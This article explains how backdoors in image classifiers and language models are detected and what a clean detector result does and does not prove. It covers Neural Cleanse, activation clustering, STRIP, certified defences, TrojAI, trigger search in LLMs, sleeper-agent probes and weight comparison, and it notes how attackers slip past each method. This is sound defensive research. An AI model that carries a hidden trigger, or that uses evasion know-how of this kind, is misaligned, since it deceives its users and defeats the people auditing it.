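Some assumption about the data is necessary here too. A defender with enough labelled examples could ignore the suspect model and train a new one, so removing the backdoor is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that a method that only queries the model cannot, in general, use substantially fewer resources if it has to work for every distribution. Even with uniform inputs, the function needs some structure, because if the correct labels are independent coin tosses, the model's outputs on other inputs give no information about the correct label at x*.

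## What current detectors test and what a clean result shows

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can guarantee their corrected answers only because they make strong assumptions about the data. Detectors for photographs or text rarely have guarantees. A typical detector computes a number that tends to be unusual when a model, dataset or input is compromised, and flags the item if the number passes a threshold. Researchers can measure how well this works only by experiment, and the results are easy to misread.

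### How much a pass is worth

Most flags are false alarms when backdoors are rare. If 1% of the models on a hub contain a backdoor, and a detector flags 95% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones, only about 16% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

A pass is more informative. Of the 9,410 models that pass, 5 have a backdoor, or about 0.05%. In general, a pass multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

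(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate),

which is 0.05/0.95 in this example, or 1/19. For the detector of altered weights that Zeng and colleagues report, the factor is about 1/10.

The detection rate in this formula must be the rate for the attack the model might contain, but published rates are averages over attacks that researchers chose to test. An attacker who knows what a detector assumes can violate the assumption, and the detection rate may then fall to the false positive rate. If it does, the factor is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

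Calculating the factor requires the false positive rate, which most papers leave out, as Pichler and colleagues complain. In one 2026 experiment, the detector FeatureRE flagged all ten backdoored models of a certain type, but also all ten clean models.

Running several detectors helps less if they tend to miss the same attacks. The factors by which their clean results lower the odds of a backdoor can be multiplied only if the detectors miss attacks independently of each other. For example, two detectors that both look for small patches will both miss a large one, so passing the second adds no evidence that a large patch is absent.

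### Outliers in internal representations

Two methods from 2018 search a training set for poisoned images using a network trained on it. Both use each image's representation, the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces for it. Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, takes the representations of all images with the same label, subtracts their average and finds the direction in which they vary most. It scores each image by its squared component in that direction, and the defender deletes the images with the highest scores. Activation clustering, by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, splits the representations of each label into two clusters. A label is suspicious if one cluster is much smaller than the other or the two are unusually far apart.

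Both methods assume that the poisoned examples of a class lie together, away from the clean ones, and that this separation is greater than the natural variation within the class. Whether it is greater depends on the share of poisoned examples. If clean representations have a variance of 1 along some direction and a share p of the class is shifted by 5 units in that direction, the total variance there is

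1 + 25·p·(1 − p).

This variance is 3.25 if 10% of the class is poisoned and about 1.25 if 1% is. Suppose the photographs in the class also differ in whether they were taken indoors or outdoors, which gives another direction a variance of 2. Spectral signatures then finds the poisoned examples at 10% poisoning, but at 1% it finds the difference between indoor and outdoor photographs, and the defender deletes the wrong images.

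Activation clustering has a similar weakness because it always splits a class into two clusters, even when the class is clean. A clean class of boats that includes a few submarines may therefore look poisoned.

A pass means that no compact group stands out within any class in this network. It doesn't rule out a small number of poisoned examples, or a change to the weights after training. The idea is still used because, as Choudhary and colleagues note, poisoning can still leave separable groups. But the two original methods have not remained effective. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, defences of this type mostly failed to protect the retrained model. The most successful recent version, by Yang and colleagues, needs trusted images of every class.

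### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a model usually has no training set to search. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the model and some clean images. For each label t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign t to images of other classes. A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The patched image is

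x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

and an optimiser minimises

(average loss of the model on x′ when t counts as the correct label) + λ · (sum of the mask values).

The first term makes the patch effective and the second keeps it small. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

The method assumes that a backdoor works as a shortcut. Getting a model to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change to the image, but in a backdoored model the yellow square is enough. The patch for the target label should therefore be much smaller than the patches for the other labels.

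For a model with ten classes, the optimiser might find patches of 52, 61, 47, 58, 66, 55, 49, 12, 63 and 57 pixels. The median is 56. The distances from the median are 4, 5, 9, 2, 10, 1, 7, 44, 7 and 1, and the median of these distances is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, which gives about 8.9. The outlier score of the eighth class is therefore 44/8.9, or 4.9. This is above the usual threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the model and identifies the eighth class as the target. The next-smallest patch, with 47 pixels, scores 1.0.

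In this model, the test misses any patch larger than about 38 pixels. If the smallest patch for the target label had 40 pixels, its score would be 1.8, and the defender would see nothing wrong. Neural Cleanse therefore tests for small patches, and a trigger that changes the whole image slightly can escape it. Eggen and colleagues say such triggers are substantially harder to find, because they leave subtle traces and often resemble ordinary variation in the data.

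The threshold also produces false positives. If the patch sizes of clean labels followed a normal distribution, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the average. A clean model with 10 labels would then have about a 21% chance of being flagged, and one with 43 labels about a 63% chance. Natural backdoors cause further false positives, since a label such as "tennis ball" may have a small patch that nobody planted.

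Later methods look for other kinds of trigger. FeatureRE (2022) searches the network's internal representations instead of the pixels, on the assumption that triggered inputs are separable from clean ones there. UNICORN (2023) uses a generative model to search the pixels and the internal representations together. DISTIL (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to construct a candidate trigger for every pair of source and target labels. It can work without any clean images, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 90 with ten labels to 999,000 with 1,000 labels.

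For all these methods, a pass means the search found no trigger of the kind it targets. The model may have no such trigger, or the optimiser may have stopped too early.

### A 2026 test of three trigger-reconstruction detectors

Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on their own backdoor, which, according to a theorem, should be hard for any efficient detector to find. They combined three types of network with three image datasets, including one of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each of the nine combinations, they made ten backdoored models and ten clean ones with the same kind of added noise.

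The table adds up the flags over all nine settings and gives each detector's mean distinguishing advantage, which would be 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Clean models flagged (of 90) | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage was 0.12, which overstates Neural Cleanse's performance. The advantage is an absolute difference, so it is positive even in the four settings where Neural Cleanse flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. With only ten models in each group, a detector that flagged a third of all models at random would have a mean advantage of about 0.17. A pass from Neural Cleanse was therefore no evidence that a model was free of this backdoor.

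FeatureRE flagged nearly every ConvNet and none of the other models, whether or not they had a backdoor. UNICORN probably did better than chance overall, and its advantage reached 0.50 in two settings. But on Vision Transformers trained to read house numbers, it flagged seven of the ten clean models and only five of the backdoored ones. Over all settings, a pass from UNICORN multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 0.83, which lowers a probability of 1% to 0.83%.

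The experiment gives little evidence about how the three detectors handle easier triggers, such as the yellow square. The detectors' false positive rates may also differ on ordinary released models, because the clean models in the test all contained artificial noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the results carry over to the original models, which give nearly the same labels. However, the detectors also use gradients or internal representations, which can differ between two models that agree on every label.

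A defender who fine-tunes a suspect model as a precaution may also be misled, because accuracy can improve while the backdoor remains. When Choudhary and colleagues trained the final layers of the backdoored ConvNets on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass through the data, but the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after 20 passes. On the traffic signs, the same fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate on ConvNets from 75.0% to 4.9%.

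### Learning from example models

Another approach treats detection as a classification problem. The defender trains many models, some clean and some with various kinds of backdoor, and then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its input can be statistics of each model's weights or, as in a 2021 method by Xu, Wang and colleagues, the model's answers to selected inputs. This approach relies on the suspect model resembling the training examples in architecture and in any backdoor it has. A pass means that the suspect looks more like the clean examples than the backdoored ones, and the result is unreliable if it looks like neither.

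The largest test of model detectors so far was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 and covered image classifiers, language models, reinforcement learning agents and other systems. According to IARPA, teams developed their detectors on specially made datasets, saw their results on a public leaderboard and submitted improved versions. At the end of each round, a separate group analysed the conditions under which the detectors worked.

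*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main detection strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on smaller models for which the defender had a set of reference models. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction required much more computation but was arguably the most successful strategy in the competition, especially as the models grew.

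Neither strategy transferred easily. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took the teams significant work. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, although the theorem does not predict which detectors will fail. A good result may not carry over even within one type of model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which hosts the leaderboard, warns that a score reflects performance on one dataset and does not measure a detector's general quality.

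Reese and colleagues also report that models can often develop natural backdoors, and that removing a known backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved. A repaired model therefore still cannot count as clean. They recommend combining checks on a model's origin with input filters and continuous monitoring.

Weight analysis may be more promising for large models if it examines individual neurons. The attack that Zeng and colleagues studied changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one model, or about 0.06%, which hardly affects an average over all neurons. But each altered neuron had a distinctive pattern that makes the edits detectable: it produced almost no output on ordinary inputs and spiked sharply when the trigger appeared. AI agents built the detectors that Zeng and colleagues tested. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) likewise reports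 that the most capable agents can identify such anomalous edits. This evidence covers only one method of altering weights, and a model that passes could still have a backdoor spread over many neurons.

### Filters on incoming inputs

STRIP, a 2019 method by Gao and colleagues, checks a single image while the model is in use. It blends the image with many clean ones and records the model's prediction for each blend. A picture of an ordinary stop sign should produce varied predictions, since each blend also contains another image. If the picture contains a strong trigger, nearly every blend should get the attacker's target label.

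Entropy measures this variety. With ten labels, it is about 3.3 bits when predictions are spread evenly, and about 0.14 bits when 98 out of 100 predictions are identical and the other two share a different label. The defender sets the threshold by measuring the entropy for clean images.

STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending and works whatever else is in the picture. An image that passes has no such trigger, but it may have a trigger whose effect depends on the rest of the image. A clean image with one very prominent object can fail the test.

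### Certified defences

Certified defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction. One of the simplest, Deep Partition Aggregation, by Levine and Feizi (2020), divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding an example affects only one model.

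If 600 of 1,000 models vote for "stop sign" and 300 vote for "speed limit", each added example can move at most one vote from the first label to the second. After 149 changes the result is 451 to 449, so "stop sign" still wins. The guarantee holds for any poisoned examples and any trigger, even if the image being classified contains that trigger.

This defence needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which the defender usually has to guess. An attacker who adds 500 examples to a training set of 50,000 exceeds the limit of 149. The defence also reduces accuracy, because each of the 1,000 models learns from only about 50 images.

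The certificate shows that the vote on this image would have been the same without the poisoned examples. It doesn't show whether an attack took place, and the winning answer could still be wrong if the image contains a pattern that fools normally trained models. The defender also has to control the training. Pichler and colleagues point out that such results for poisoned data do not apply to someone who receives only a finished model.

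### Searching for triggers in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and testing a million per second would take about 10 billion years. Neural Cleanse can avoid such a search because pixel values can be adjusted gradually, so the optimiser can follow the gradient towards a better patch, but tokens have no intermediate values. The defender also can't check each target label in turn, because the bad output could be any text or action, such as insecure code or a harmful command. Reese and colleagues conclude that these problems make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

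Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know which bad behaviour to look for. They give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". This mechanically resembles a backdoor, and a model has a practically unlimited number of such conditional behaviours, so a detector that searched for all of them would produce many false positives.

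The tests used a few hundred backdoored models, trained from open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. When the trigger was present, some models answered harmful requests and others changed the sentiment of their answers. The defender knew the attacker's aim and had the models' weights, but not the training data.

The simplest method tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, adding each to a set of harmful prompts. In most models, the planted one-token trigger was among the most effective at making the model comply. But many other tokens also worked, and in one model the planted trigger ranked near the middle. The scan therefore showed that a model was easy to manipulate, but it did not reliably identify the trigger. It would be much less useful for longer triggers.

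Hughes and colleagues also tried GCG, an algorithm that uses gradients to choose which tokens to change. It found general-purpose jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) but none of the planted triggers. A variant designed to also rotate the model's internal direction for refusal did no better. They then measured curvature, or how sharply a single token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, and recovered 42% of the triggers. The idea is that a planted trigger disconnects refusal from the weights that normally produce it, whereas a jailbreak only weakens the refusal.

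The backdoored models also differed from models fine-tuned on clean data in other ways. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, ranged from 7.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. On three other tests the difference was mostly close to zero. The backdoored models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper about this benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

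Hughes and colleagues consider their attacks unrealistically crude, and think a model with such visible side effects would probably never be deployed. A detection method's failures on these attacks are therefore more informative than its successes, because a method that cannot find a crude backdoor is unlikely to find a careful one. Its successes may depend on side effects that a careful attacker would avoid.

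Some triggers are ideas rather than fixed strings, for example any sign that the year is 2028. In *Discovering backdoor triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the bad action and wants to find out what triggers it. They searched for changes to a model's internal activations that produce the action, and compared these with features that had readable descriptions. This worked well in simple test models, and Qin turned the descriptions into a working prompt in about ten minutes. The methods failed in more realistic settings. The simple models were also easier cases, because their training had made a wide range of prompts work as triggers.

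In February 2026, Microsoft published a method that does not require the defender to know the bad behaviour. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the defender prompts the model to reproduce text from its training and tests fragments of that text as possible triggers. A pass means that the method recognised no trigger in the recovered text. The method could miss a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, because there may be no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

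### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Many open language models are fine-tuned versions of a base model that anyone can download. A defender who trusts the base model can limit the search to what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of the two models on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text similar to its fine-tuning data, which can reveal a narrow subject even to someone who has never seen the data.

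*Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and finds the main directions of the difference. While the model is in use, a monitor flags any input whose activations are unusually strong along one of these directions. The method assumes that fine-tuning introduced the backdoor and that the backdoor accounts for a large part of the change in weights. In the best case, it stopped 100% of the attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%.

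Shone and Dunlap (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, with support from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model to find the neurons behind hidden behaviours, including backdoors, that researchers had trained into test models. This helped an auditor find the behaviours from the weights.

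In *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026), the defender trains a second model to match the suspect model's activations and then compares the two. One suspect model promoted redistributive economic policies, but only if the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for an opinion on policy. Either condition alone had almost no effect. The method pointed to both conditions, with no prior information that the trigger had two parts. It gave a strong signal on prompts that contained the trigger and often a weaker one on similar prompts. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if none of the defender's prompts come near the trigger.

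All four methods have trouble with a backdoor that was already in the base model. Fine-tuning may also change a model a great deal for legitimate reasons. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. All of these models differ from their originals, so a difference alone doesn't show whether the same person also added a backdoor.

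### Probing activations for a hidden intention

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tried to detect bad behaviour directly, with no base model and no knowledge of the trigger. The researchers asked a backdoored model general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between its activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to define a direction. On new prompts, the component of the activations along this direction predicted whether the model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%.

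This kind of probe checks one prompt at a time. It assumes that the model represents its misbehaviour along the same direction as its answers to the general questions. Researchers deliberately trained backdoors into all the test models. That training may have made the direction unusually prominent, so the score might not hold for other models.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. Steering along a probe direction built from six of these questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

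This result does not contradict Anthropic's, because Harabor and colleagues did not test whether the probe could detect anything. A direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without helping to cause the behaviour. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a user who tries to disable a possible backdoor by steering should read some of the model's longer answers as well as check its test scores.

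### Harmless models that look backdoored

False positives are a particular problem for language models because developers often train them to behave differently under specific conditions. Microsoft notes that benign failures can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had used "unlearning" to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than delete it, and the unlearning that generalised best appeared to work through a mechanism similar to a backdoor. A detector that looks for such mechanisms could correctly flag one in these models, even though nobody had attacked them. The defender would then have to find out what the mechanism does and who put it there.
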